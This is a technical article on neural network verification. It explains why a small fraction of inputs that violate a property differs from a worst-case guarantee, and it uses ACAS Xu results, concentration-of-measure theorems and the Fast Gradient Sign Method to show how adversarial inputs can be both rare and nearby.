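# What a small fraction of violating inputs does and does not imply about neural network safety

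## What is a violation fraction, and how does it differ from a worst-case guarantee?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the readings of a robot's distance sensors into a choice of movement, or the pixels of an image into a label. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs on a finite set of examples are good enough. This does not guarantee good outputs on other inputs, and researchers have known since 2013 that a network with excellent test results can give a wrong output after a very slight change to an input. Researchers in neural network verification try to establish, by proof or by measurement, how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs.

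Verification starts from a region, which is the set of inputs under examination, such as a box of allowed sensor readings or a small ball around one image. It also needs a safety property, which is a requirement that the output should meet everywhere in the region. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot with a laser scanner, which must not choose to move forward if its frontal readings lie between 0.01 and 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the closest distance to an obstacle. A violation is an input in the region on which the network breaks the property. The property can be reduced to a single number, the score, which rises towards zero as an input nears violation and is zero or above when it violates. For a robot whose network gives each movement a value and picks the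 highest, the score could be the value of "forward" minus the highest value among the other movements.

The violation fraction is the share of an input region that violations fill. The papers on counting call it the violation rate. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the region contains no violations at all, and a network with such a guarantee has worst-case robustness over that region. "Almost no violations" and "no violations" are different claims, and evidence for one is often worthless as evidence for the other.

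### Both questions on a network with two inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counting question for general networks and illustrated it on a network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. For the input (1, 0), the weighted sums at the hidden units are 5 and −1. Each hidden unit then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, z), which keeps the 5 and turns the −1 into 0. A weighted sum of these two values gives the output, −5.

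Let the region be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and let the property be that the output is never negative. Then (1, 0) is a violation. The natural score is the output with its sign flipped, which is 5 at this input. (An output of exactly zero is acceptable here, so the violations are the inputs with a score strictly above zero. The detail looks pedantic, but it matters further on.)

Write $P(x)$ for "x lies in the region", $N(x)$ for the network's output, and $Q(y)$ for "the output y breaks the property". The yes/no question is whether

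$$\exists x:\; P(x)\wedge Q(N(x)).$$

Verifiers return SAT ("satisfiable") when a violating input exists and UNSAT when none does, so SAT means the property fails. In the example, the result is SAT, and the single input (1, 0) is enough to prove it.

The counting question asks for the ratio

$$\text{violation fraction}=\frac{\#\{x:\;P(x)\wedge Q(N(x))\}}{\#\{x:\;P(x)\}}.$$

Counting violations requires a finite set of points, so the example rounds each input to two decimal places. Each input can then take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so the region contains 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. Of these, 8,951 (87.7%) are violations.

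The exact algorithm behind that number uses an ordinary yes/no verifier to check whether the region contains a violation, and then whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If both exist, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. It counts every point in a piece made up entirely of violations and none in a piece without violations.

Real sensor readings vary continuously, and a continuous region has infinitely many points. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly read the count as the portion of the input space that violates. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that this is a special case of a more general problem, computing a probability over a network's outputs. With $s(x)$ for the score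 and $D$ for a distribution over the region, the violation fraction is

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,s(x)\ge 0\,],$$

and counting corresponds to a uniform $D$. The same network, region and property have a different $p$ under a different distribution, so a fraction quoted without its distribution is an incomplete measurement.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

When 87.7% of inputs violate the property, a verifier isn't needed to find a violation, because the chance that ten random inputs all miss is about one in a billion. Smaller fractions occur in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft and a standard benchmark. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers describing the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU units, and assigns a score to each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One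 advisory is "clear of conflict", which means that no manoeuvre is necessary.

Property φ2 requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost of the five advisories. The score is the cost of "clear of conflict" minus the highest cost among the other four.

On the network labelled 2_7, Marzari and colleagues ran a leading yes/no verifier, which returned SAT after 8.12 seconds. A SAT answer provides one violating encounter but doesn't show how many others exist. Their approximate counting algorithm took four hours and placed the violation fraction between 2.35% and 5.22%, at 99% confidence. If encounters are uniform over the region, that is between one in 43 and one in 19. The single counterexample would have been just as consistent with one in a trillion. Corsi and colleagues also object that a SAT answer doesn't show whether an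 agent breaks the property almost always or only in extremely rare edge cases.

Counting also lets us rank networks that violate the same property, which is useful to someone who has to choose between them. For φ2, Boetius and colleagues list exact fractions of 0.15% on network 4_9, 1.43% on 4_3 and 2.20% on 5_8. A yes/no verifier returns SAT for all three, although the fraction on 5_8 is about fifteen times that on 4_9.

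An estimated violation fraction can also leave open whether a network has a worst-case guarantee. The approximate count gives an interval from 0% to 2.50% for network 3_2 and from 0% to 2.54% for network 3_3, which is too similar to tell the two apart. Yet *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) found through exact analysis that φ2 fails on 3_2 and holds on 3_3. (Marzari and colleagues list 3_3 among the networks that break φ2, but this looks like a slip, because their own verifier run returned UNSAT for it.)

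Even a bound that holds with certainty, rather than with some confidence, cannot show whether a network has violations if its range includes zero violations. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes such bounds for a version of φ2 with Gaussian inputs. On network 1_6, the probability of satisfying the property lies between 0.9847 and 1.0000, so the network could be perfect or could fail 1.5% of the time. On network 2_9, the upper end is 0.99994, which proves that violations exist because it is below 1.

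### How hard the two questions are

The gap between eight seconds and four hours reflects how much of the region each tool has to check. Both kinds of tool typically split the region into smaller and smaller pieces. Marzari and colleagues explain in their paper on scaling that a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds, whereas an exact count has to settle every piece. A proof that no violation exists cannot stop early either, and the UNSAT answer on network 3_3 took 74 seconds, about nine times as long as the SAT answer on 2_7. Exact counting is now feasible on some of these networks, but Boetius and colleagues cite running times of 4.5 to 12.5 hours.

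The two problems belong to different complexity classes. The yes/no problem of whether a violation exists is in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed violation. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that it remains NP-complete for networks with fixed-precision arithmetic, so the result does not depend on idealised weights of unlimited precision.

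Counting is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. The proof by Marzari and colleagues reuses Katz's translation of logic into a network. Take a formula made of clauses, each of which says that at least one of three statements is true, and let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. A small piece of network computes

$$1-\max(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)),$$

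which is 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Negation is $1-x$. A final unit adds up the clauses, and with $n$ clauses its output is $n$ exactly when all of them hold. Now declare an output of $n$ to be the violation. Every assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to one violation and every violation to one such assignment, so whoever counts the violations has counted the solutions of the formula, a problem that Leslie Valiant showed to be #P-complete in 1979.

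Unless P equals NP, no method answers every instance of the yes/no question in polynomial time. The same is true of exact counting, since an exact count also answers the yes/no question. Both results concern the hardest instances, and Boetius and colleagues rightly add that such results do not determine which problems people can solve in practice.

### From the average to the worst case

Some guarantees are stronger than "the network does well on average" but weaker than "the network never fails". *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes them for the case where the region is a neighbourhood of one input $x$ with correct label $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$ shifts the input to $x+\delta$, and a loss $\ell(\delta)$ measures how bad the network's answer is there. A distribution $r$ over $\Delta$, often uniform, gives the likelihood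 of each perturbation.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With that loss, each guarantee becomes a statement about the violation fraction $p$ around $x$.

| Guarantee | Quantity to keep low | When it is zero under the 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[\ell(\delta)]$ | when $p=0$ (its value is always $p$ itself) |
| Probabilistic robustness at tolerance $\rho$ | $u(\rho)=\inf\{u:\Pr_{\delta\sim r}[\ell(\delta)>u]\le\rho\}$ | when $p\le\rho$ |
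| Essential supremum | $u(0)$ | when $p=0$ |
| True supremum | $\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\delta)$ | when no perturbation in $\Delta$ violates |

The quantity $u(\rho)$ is the smallest ceiling that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations. A tolerance of 0.01 allows the network to do anything at all, however bad, on 1% of the neighbourhood. Lowering the tolerance tightens the requirement, and for $\rho\ge\rho'$ the quantities line up as

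$$u(\rho)\;\le\;u(\rho')\;\le\;u(0)\;\le\;\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\delta).$$

The average loss has no fixed place in this chain, except that it cannot exceed the essential supremum. Suppose the loss is 0 on 99% of perturbations and 1,000 on the remaining 1%. The average is 10, the ceiling at tolerance 0.01 is 0, and the supremum is 1,000. This network would fail a requirement for low average loss but meet one for probabilistic robustness at 1%.

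The essential supremum ignores any set of perturbations that has probability zero under $r$, so it can be lower than the true supremum, which accounts for every perturbation. Robey and colleagues propose training networks at a small positive tolerance because they argue that training against the worst case makes a network overcompensate for rare events. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee covers most perturbations, not all.

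### Two fractions that sound the same

So far we have considered a fixed region. When there are many inputs, each with its own neighbourhood, "the fraction of violations" can mean at least two things.

Around a single input $x$, one can ask what share of perturbations cause an error:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\,[\,h(x+\delta)\neq y\,],$$

where $h$ is the classifier. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness through the complement of this number, the expected share of perturbed inputs whose label stays the same, and also averages it over all inputs to describe the network as a whole.

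Alternatively, one can ask what share of inputs have at least one violation within reach:

$$a=\Pr_{(x,y)}\,[\,\exists\,\delta\in\Delta:\;h(x+\delta)\neq y\,].$$

Reports of adversarial accuracy are based on this quantity. Researchers estimate adversarial accuracy by attacking every image in a test set and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a violation that such an attack finds close to an ordinary input.

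The average of $p(x)$ cannot exceed $a$, because an input with no violation nearby contributes zero to both. But the average can be much smaller than $a$. If every input has violations on one millionth of its neighbourhood, the average of $p(x)$ is 0.0001% while $a$ is 100%. The same network could then be described as 99.9999% robust based on the average of $p(x)$, or 0% robust based on $a$.

A compromise is to choose a tolerance $\rho$ and measure the share of inputs for which $p(x)>\rho$. By Markov's inequality, that share is at most the average of $p(x)$ divided by $\rho$. For example, if the average is one in a million, at most one input in a thousand has $p(x)$ above one in a thousand. As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the bound grows without limit, so it does not constrain $a$.

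In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) use a fraction over pairs of inputs. They draw two inputs from the real-world input distribution, keep the pair if the inputs lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other, and require the outputs to be similarly close with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They argue for accepting a small $\epsilon$ explicitly in non-malicious settings, where failing on an input may be tolerable if that input is highly unlikely to arise. This is reasonable when a random process picks the inputs, but it gives no protection against someone who picks them on purpose, and in that case the relevant number is $a$.

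### Why a fraction of zero may not mean none

If a region contains no violations, the violation fraction is zero under every distribution on it, so a fraction above zero means that the region contains a violation.

Whether a small violation fraction implies a worst-case guarantee depends on whether the region is finite. If $k$ of $N$ equally weighted points violate, the fraction is $k/N$, and its smallest value above zero is $1/N$. An upper bound on the fraction therefore rules out violations only if it is below $1/N$. For the two-input grid, this threshold is 1/10,201, or about 0.01%, which is achievable. An ACAS Xu region with a thousand steps along each of its five inputs has $10^{15}$ points, so the bound would have to be below $10^{-15}$. The upper bound of 2.54% for network 3_3 is thirteen orders of magnitude too large, even though the network has no violations. If the points have unequal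 weights, the threshold is the probability of the least likely point, which may be lower still.

On a continuous region even a fraction of exactly zero is not enough. Consider a network with two ReLU units that computes

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)=|x_1-x_2|$$

on the unit square, with the property that the output must be above zero. The network breaks it wherever the two inputs are equal, for instance at (0.5, 0.5). These violations form a diagonal line, and a line has no area. The violation fraction is zero, the essential supremum of the 0–1 loss is 0, and the true supremum is 1. Rounding changes the picture: on the grid of 10,201 points, 101 lie on the diagonal, so the same network has a violation fraction of 0.99%. With three decimals instead of two it would be 0.1%.

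However, a uniform violation fraction of exactly zero does rule out violations if the property breaks only at scores strictly above zero, as in the example of Marzari and colleagues. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so any violation in a box of inputs comes with a positive-volume patch of further violations around it. But the patch can be arbitrarily small, so a positive upper bound on the fraction, however tiny, does not by itself rule out violations, and random sampling cannot show that the fraction is exactly zero.

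*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that returns boxes of inputs with a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.5% of each box is safe. For one small network, the method returned 252 boxes, and an exact count found no violations in 250 of them. The other two met the 99.5% guarantee but still contained unsafe inputs, which made up less than 0.05% of each box.

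## How can violations be almost absent from a region and still lie close to almost every input?

Violations can be both rare and close because a region can have thousands of dimensions. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A random perturbation spreads its length over 3,072 directions, so it moves only slightly along any one of them. If a short step in one particular direction breaks the property, even random perturbations many times longer than that step almost never move far enough in that direction.

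The arithmetic is simplest for a flat boundary, where the score is zero along a plane and all the violations lie on or beyond it. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so a single plane often approximates it reasonably well near one input, though not across a whole region.

### Noise from a ball

Take an input $x_0$ at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary, and draw points uniformly from the ball of radius $R$ around it, with $R$ larger than $\varepsilon$. The violations form a cap, the part of the ball that the plane cuts off. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that with $n$ inputs the violation fraction $p$ satisfies

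$$p\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

A short argument gives this bound. Let $c$ be the point of the boundary nearest to $x_0$. A point $z$ in the cap has moved some distance $a\ge\varepsilon$ towards the boundary, so its squared distance from $c$ is

$$\|z-x_0\|^2-2\varepsilon a+\varepsilon^2\;\le\;R^2-\varepsilon^2.$$

The cap therefore fits inside the far half of a smaller ball around $c$ with radius $\sqrt{R^2-\varepsilon^2}$. Volume in $n$ dimensions grows with the $n$th power of the radius, which gives the bound.

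If the noise reaches twice as far as the boundary, the smaller ball has 87% of the radius of the larger one. In three dimensions, this makes little difference to the volume, and the cap holds 15.6% of the larger ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the ratio of the two balls' volumes is 0.87 to the power 3,072, which is practically zero.

| Noise radius | Upper bound on the violation fraction for 3,072 inputs |
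|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon$ | about $10^{-192}$ |
| $5\varepsilon$ | $3\times10^{-28}$ |
| $10\varepsilon$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| $20\varepsilon$ | 1% |

If we draw random points at five times the distance to the boundary, we should expect to draw more than $10^{27}$ of them before one violates. The violation at distance $\varepsilon$ still exists, and a search that follows the slope of the score moves directly toward it.

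The table also shows that violations become common only when the noise is tens of times longer than $\varepsilon$. This is because a random perturbation of length $R$ typically moves about $R/\sqrt n$ towards the boundary, and with $n = 3072$, $\sqrt n$ is about 55.

To extend this from a single input to a whole population, Sutton and colleagues place two classes of data in overlapping balls of radius 1, with their centres at distance $\varepsilon$ on either side of the boundary. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre, so nearly all the data lie at a distance of about $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. For uniform data with 10,000 input dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, their bounds imply that the classifier labels at least 99.9998% of the data correctly, and that at least 99.9998% of the data have an error within distance 0.1. Yet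 the bounds also imply that a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius 0.1 produces an error in at most 0.003% of cases.

The gap depends on the margin between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also study two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with the boundary running between them. Data points then typically lie about $1/\sqrt n$ from the boundary, and this distance shrinks as fast as the sideways movement of the noise. Suppose the noise comes from a ball of the same radius as the data. Half of the perturbations point towards the boundary, and half of those move far enough to cross it, so a quarter cause errors in any number of dimensions. Random sampling therefore misses the violations because of the margin, which is normally a desirable feature.

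The same paper also covers boundaries that bend, as long as their slope is limited, but the bound weakens as the permitted slope grows.

### Noise from a box

Verification regions are often boxes. Let each input vary independently and uniformly by up to $\eta$ in either direction, and let the score be linear with equal weights:

$$s(x_0+\delta)=-m+w\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i .$$

The worst perturbation moves every input by $\eta$ and raises the score by $wn\eta$. Suppose that the margin $m$ is half of this. Violations certainly exist, because moving every input by $\eta/2$ brings the score to zero. A random perturbation reaches one only if its components add up to at least $n\eta/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded quantities, gives

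$$p\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(n\eta/2)^2}{n\,(2\eta)^2}\right)=e^{-n/8}.$$

For $n = 3{,}072$ inputs, this is about $10^{-167}$. The random positive and negative terms largely cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt n$, while the worst-case sum grows like $n$.

A violation that takes half of the permitted change is not especially close, so consider a smaller margin. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, and a common test region allows every colour value to change by up to eight levels. Suppose that changing every value by one level in its worst direction is enough to cause a violation. The margin is then a share $c = 1/8$ of what the worst perturbation can reach, and Hoeffding's bound on the violation fraction, $e^{-c^2n/2}$, is about $4\times10^{-11}$. A normal approximation is more accurate and puts the fraction near $10^{-33}$. An invisible change can therefore break the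 property even though no feasible amount of random sampling would reveal a violation.

Having many inputs isn't enough to produce this effect, because the score must also depend on many of them. With unequal weights, the number $n$ in the bound becomes

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i|w_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single input determines the score. In the single-input case, a margin of half the reach leaves violations in a quarter of the box, however many irrelevant inputs there are. With five equally weighted inputs the fraction is 2.5%, and about 40 random samples find a violation on average. This is the same order of magnitude as the fractions measured on several of the ACAS Xu networks, which also have five inputs, although those networks are not linear. So experience with small control networks is a poor guide to what random testing can find in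 an image classifier.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise changes each input by an independent normal amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the boundary is flat, only the movement towards it matters, and this movement is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A boundary at distance $d$ then gives

$$p=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

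*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, that distance is 0.23, whatever the number of inputs $n$. The typical distance of a noisy sample from $x_0$ is $\sigma\sqrt n$, which grows with the number of inputs. With three inputs, a typical sample is 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. With 3,072 inputs, it is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

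The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting errors from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles it, from 0.23 to 0.48. A distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of about $3\times10^{-7}$, and a distance of 1 requires about $10^{-23}$. The required error rate is still unrealistically low with stronger noise. For ImageNet photographs, which are larger, an image altered by a distance of 5 can still look almost unchanged. Ford and colleagues estimate that keeping every error at least that far away under noise with $\sigma=0.6$ would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$, and the formula gives about $4\times10^{-17}$.

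The formula can also be reassuring, because a lower error rate implies a larger distance to the boundary, provided the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues found that several trained image classifiers nearly match the formula, but they also discuss a digit classifier that departs from it. That classifier became more robust to small changes and less accurate in noise.

### Without the flat boundary

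One direction of the argument holds for violation sets of any shape. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from Christer Borell's 1975 work. In the plane, the disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area, so a narrow band around a disc adds less area than an equally wide band around any other shape of that area. The inequality is a similar result for Gaussian distributions. Of all sets with a given probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least probability when a band is added around it.

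Let $E$ be any set of violations with probability $p$ under Gaussian noise around $x_0$. For every distance $t$, the inequality is

$$\Pr\,[\,\text{a noisy point lies within } t \text{ of } E\,]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half at $t=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so if $p$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy point to the nearest violation is at most this value, the same expression as before.

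If $\sigma=0.1$ and the network has 3,072 inputs, as before, and one noisy point in a million is a violation, then at least half of the noisy points lie within 0.48 of a violation and at least 99% lie within 0.71. Two noisy points drawn at random are typically 7.8 apart, so almost every noisy point is much closer to a violation than to a typical other noisy point. This holds for any network and any property with that violation fraction.

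The inequality sets an upper limit on the median distance but no lower limit. For a given violation fraction, the median distance is largest when the violations fill a half-space. If they instead fill a thin slab close to $x_0$, making the slab thinner can reduce the violation fraction as far as we like, even to $10^{-30}$, while about half of the noisy points stay within 0.07 of the slab. A small violation fraction therefore shows at most how far away the violations could be.

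The inequality also doesn't apply to $x_0$ itself. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on every point more than 5 units from $x_0$ and right on every point closer than that. Nearly all noisy samples lie between 5.3 and 5.8 units away, so the error rate in noise is nearly 100%, yet the clean input has no error within 5 units. Ford and colleagues prove that a nonzero error rate implies nearby errors for noisy images, but for clean images they rely on the observation that the networks behave roughly as if their boundaries were flat.

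Uniform distributions on boxes obey a similar inequality. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give one for the unit cube. If violations fill a fraction $p$ of it, the share of the cube within straight-line distance $t$ of a violation is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{2\pi}\,t\right).$$

The bound also holds for any region whose sides are equally long, with $t$ measured in side lengths. If one input in a million is a violation, at least 99% of the inputs in the region lie within 2.8 side lengths of a violation. If the fraction is only $10^{-100}$, that distance rises to 9.4 side lengths. Both distances are short in a region with 3,072 dimensions, where two random inputs are typically 22.6 side lengths apart. In a region with five dimensions, the bound of 2.8 is useless because even opposite corners are only 2.2 side lengths apart.

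The bound is also weak when the limit is on the change to each input, as in the example with brightness levels. Suppose the violations are all the points whose first input exceeds one half. Allowing every input to change by up to 8/255 of the side length brings only another 3% of the cube within reach, because changing the other inputs doesn't affect whether a point is a violation. So no theorem that covers every violation set can give a strong bound here. The margins in the box example were tiny because the score depended on thousands of inputs.

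### Do these theorems describe real images?

Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it through the function

$$\alpha(t)=\sup\,\{\,1-\mu(A_t)\;:\;\mu(A)\ge\tfrac12\,\},$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution and $A_t$ is the set of all points within $t$ of $A$. It is the largest share of the space that can lie further than $t$ from a set with at least half the probability. On high-dimensional spheres and similar spaces, this share falls exponentially as $t$ grows.

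Several groups used such results to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier that assigns a label to every point of the unit cube. At least one class in any such problem receives no more than half of the cube. Everything outside that class's territory then fills at least half of the cube, and expanding it by $t$ covers almost all of the rest. The points that stay safe have a volume of at most $e^{-2\pi t^2}/(2\pi t)$. Real images of the class may be unusually common in that safe part, so let $U$ be the highest density of the class, where 1 is the density of a uniform distribution. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within distance $t$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

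$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi t^2}}{2\pi t}.$$

If the class is uniform over the cube, $U$ is 1, and the probability is at least 99.97% at $t=1$. The result looks severe because a distance of 1 is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 for images of CIFAR-10's size.

The bound depends strongly on $U$, however. Suppose that images of the class use only half the range of each colour value and are spread evenly within it. Then $U=2^{3072}$, which is about $10^{925}$, and the bound becomes informative only at a distance of about 18. Two random images of the class are typically 11 apart, so the theorem no longer describes a small change. Real photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

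Shafahi and colleagues recognise this. They imagine enlarging each image of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing every pixel with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels. They prove that the limit on robustness scales with the image. The perturbation that fools every classifier becomes $b$ times as long, and so does the image when treated as a vector. More dimensions alone therefore do not make the problem harder, and they conclude that the data distribution is the main cause of vulnerability. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how distance is measured.

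Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the input dimension. This is because removing a layer of fixed thickness from the surface of a high-dimensional set removes nearly all its volume. They also prove a converse for classes that occupy well-separated sets. In their example, one class lies on a sphere within distance 0.1 of a point $P$, with all distances up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class is spread over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from $P$ separates them. A perturbation of length 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across it, whatever the dimension. This doesn't contradict the inevitability theorem for the sphere, because the first class's density is unbounded,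 which makes the theorem's guarantee empty.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tried to find out which case is closer to real photographs by searching for sets of images that a classifier could get wrong while few other images lay close to them. On CIFAR-10, it found a set containing 5.94% of the test images. Only 18.13% of the test images were in that set or could be moved into it by changing each colour value by up to 8/255. Under strong concentration of measure, almost all images would have been that close to the set.

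They then compared this limit with a leading robust network of the time, which misclassified 12.70% of ordinary test images and 52.96% under attack. A set of errors that started at about the same size, 14.22%, grew only to 29.21%, so concentration can't account for the rest of the network's failures. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, with 8.28% for the set and 10.70% for the network. These estimates show that a suitable set of errors exists, but not that training could produce a classifier with those errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether better classifiers are achievable or whether something else prevents them.

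Later work has not restored the stronger claim. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and concludes that the theorem alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. Other work makes assumptions about the network instead of the data. For example, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies image-processing networks with random weights.

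The dispute is about natural images, whose distribution nobody knows. It matters less for violation fractions, which usually refer to a distribution the tester chose, such as a uniform distribution over a box or Gaussian noise around one image. These distributions are spread out by construction, and the inequalities for the box and for Gaussian noise apply to them fully. The inequalities don't show whether violations lie equally close to natural images.

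### What a small tolerance costs

The same geometry explains a result about probabilistic robustness, which allows violations on a share $\rho$ of the perturbations around each input. Robey and colleagues compare it with worst-case robustness in a two-class model. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the two centres lie at distance $m$ on either side of the origin. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\varepsilon < m$.

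With a flat boundary, a correctly classified input fails the requirement if the boundary cuts off more than a share $\rho$ of its ball. Let $v_\rho$ be the distance from the centre of the ball at which a plane cuts off exactly that share. Every input closer to the boundary than $v_\rho$ fails. At zero tolerance this distance is the full radius, $v_0=\varepsilon$. For any fixed tolerance above zero and a large number of inputs,

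$$v_\rho\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Their Proposition 4.1 follows from this. Among linear classifiers, the lowest failure rate at tolerance $\rho$ exceeds the lowest ordinary error rate by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for every fixed $\rho>0$. At $\rho=0$ the excess doesn't shrink with the number of inputs.

For a worked example, let the two classes be equally common, with $m=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and 3,072 inputs.

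| Requirement | Share of inputs that fail |
|---|---|
| Correct label on the unperturbed input | 2.3% |
| Errors on at most 1% of perturbations | 2.5% |
| Errors on at most one perturbation in a million | 2.8% |
| No errors on any perturbation | 15.9% |

Robey and colleagues see this as evidence that worst-case robustness is too strict. They argue that a tiny set of perturbations causes almost all of the loss of accuracy, so a designer who accepts errors on that set can get robustness to all the others with almost no loss. They also construct learning problems in which worst-case robustness needs more training examples than ordinary learning, while probabilistic robustness does not.

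Probabilistic robustness may also be easy to achieve because it requires so little. In the worked example, the best linear classifier is the same for all four requirements. It assigns each input to the class with the nearer centre, and the formula in Proposition 4.1 reduces to this rule whenever the classes are equally common. The failure rate rises from 2.8% to 15.9% only because the last requirement includes violations that the others exclude. About 13% of inputs have an error within distance 1 and still pass at a tolerance of one in a million.

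The second interpretation is more convincing in this model, because an ordinary classifier meets the relaxed requirement almost automatically. The first is stronger where training against the worst case changes the classifier and lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs, as Robey and colleagues report for images. But their image classifier, trained to tolerate a small share of errors, failed under attack on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 test images.

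## How does a search find violations that random sampling misses?

The number of draws random sampling needs to find a violation depends only on the violation fraction $p$, not on how close the draws land to a violation. Each draw hits a violation with probability $p$, so the first hit takes $1/p$ draws on average, and the chance that $N$ draws all miss is $(1-p)^N$. A computer that checks a million inputs a second needs about twelve days on average if $p$ is $10^{-12}$, and about three million years if $p$ is $10^{-20}$.

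A gradient search gets more information from each input it tries than random sampling does. The gradient of the score lists, for each input value, the slope at which the score changes as that value rises. For a network with 3,072 inputs, backpropagation (the procedure that also computes slopes during training) produces all 3,072 slopes with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. The total computation then depends on the number of steps in the search, which depends on how the score varies between the starting point and a violation.

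### A single step

The simplest version is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015. It needs a starting input $x_0$, a score $s$ and a limit $\eta$ on the change to each value. It computes the gradient at $x_0$, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every value by the full $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$x_1=x_0+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla s(x_0)\big).$$

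If a value is outside its permitted range, such as a brightness above the maximum, the method resets it to the nearest permitted value. Running the network once more, this time on $x_1$, shows whether $x_1$ is a violation.

Recall the linear score on a box with 3,072 inputs, $s(x_0+\delta)=-m+w\sum_i\delta_i$, with a margin $m$ of half the worst-case reach, $wn\eta/2$. For positive $w$, every slope equals $w$ and every sign is $+1$, so the step raises every value by $\eta$:

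$$s(x_1)=-\tfrac12wn\eta+wn\eta=\tfrac12wn\eta>0.$$

The search found a violation with one gradient and one check, although violations fill at most about $10^{-167}$ of the box. Sutton and colleagues describe a common refinement that searches along the same direction for the smallest step that reaches a violation. Here that step is $\eta/2$.

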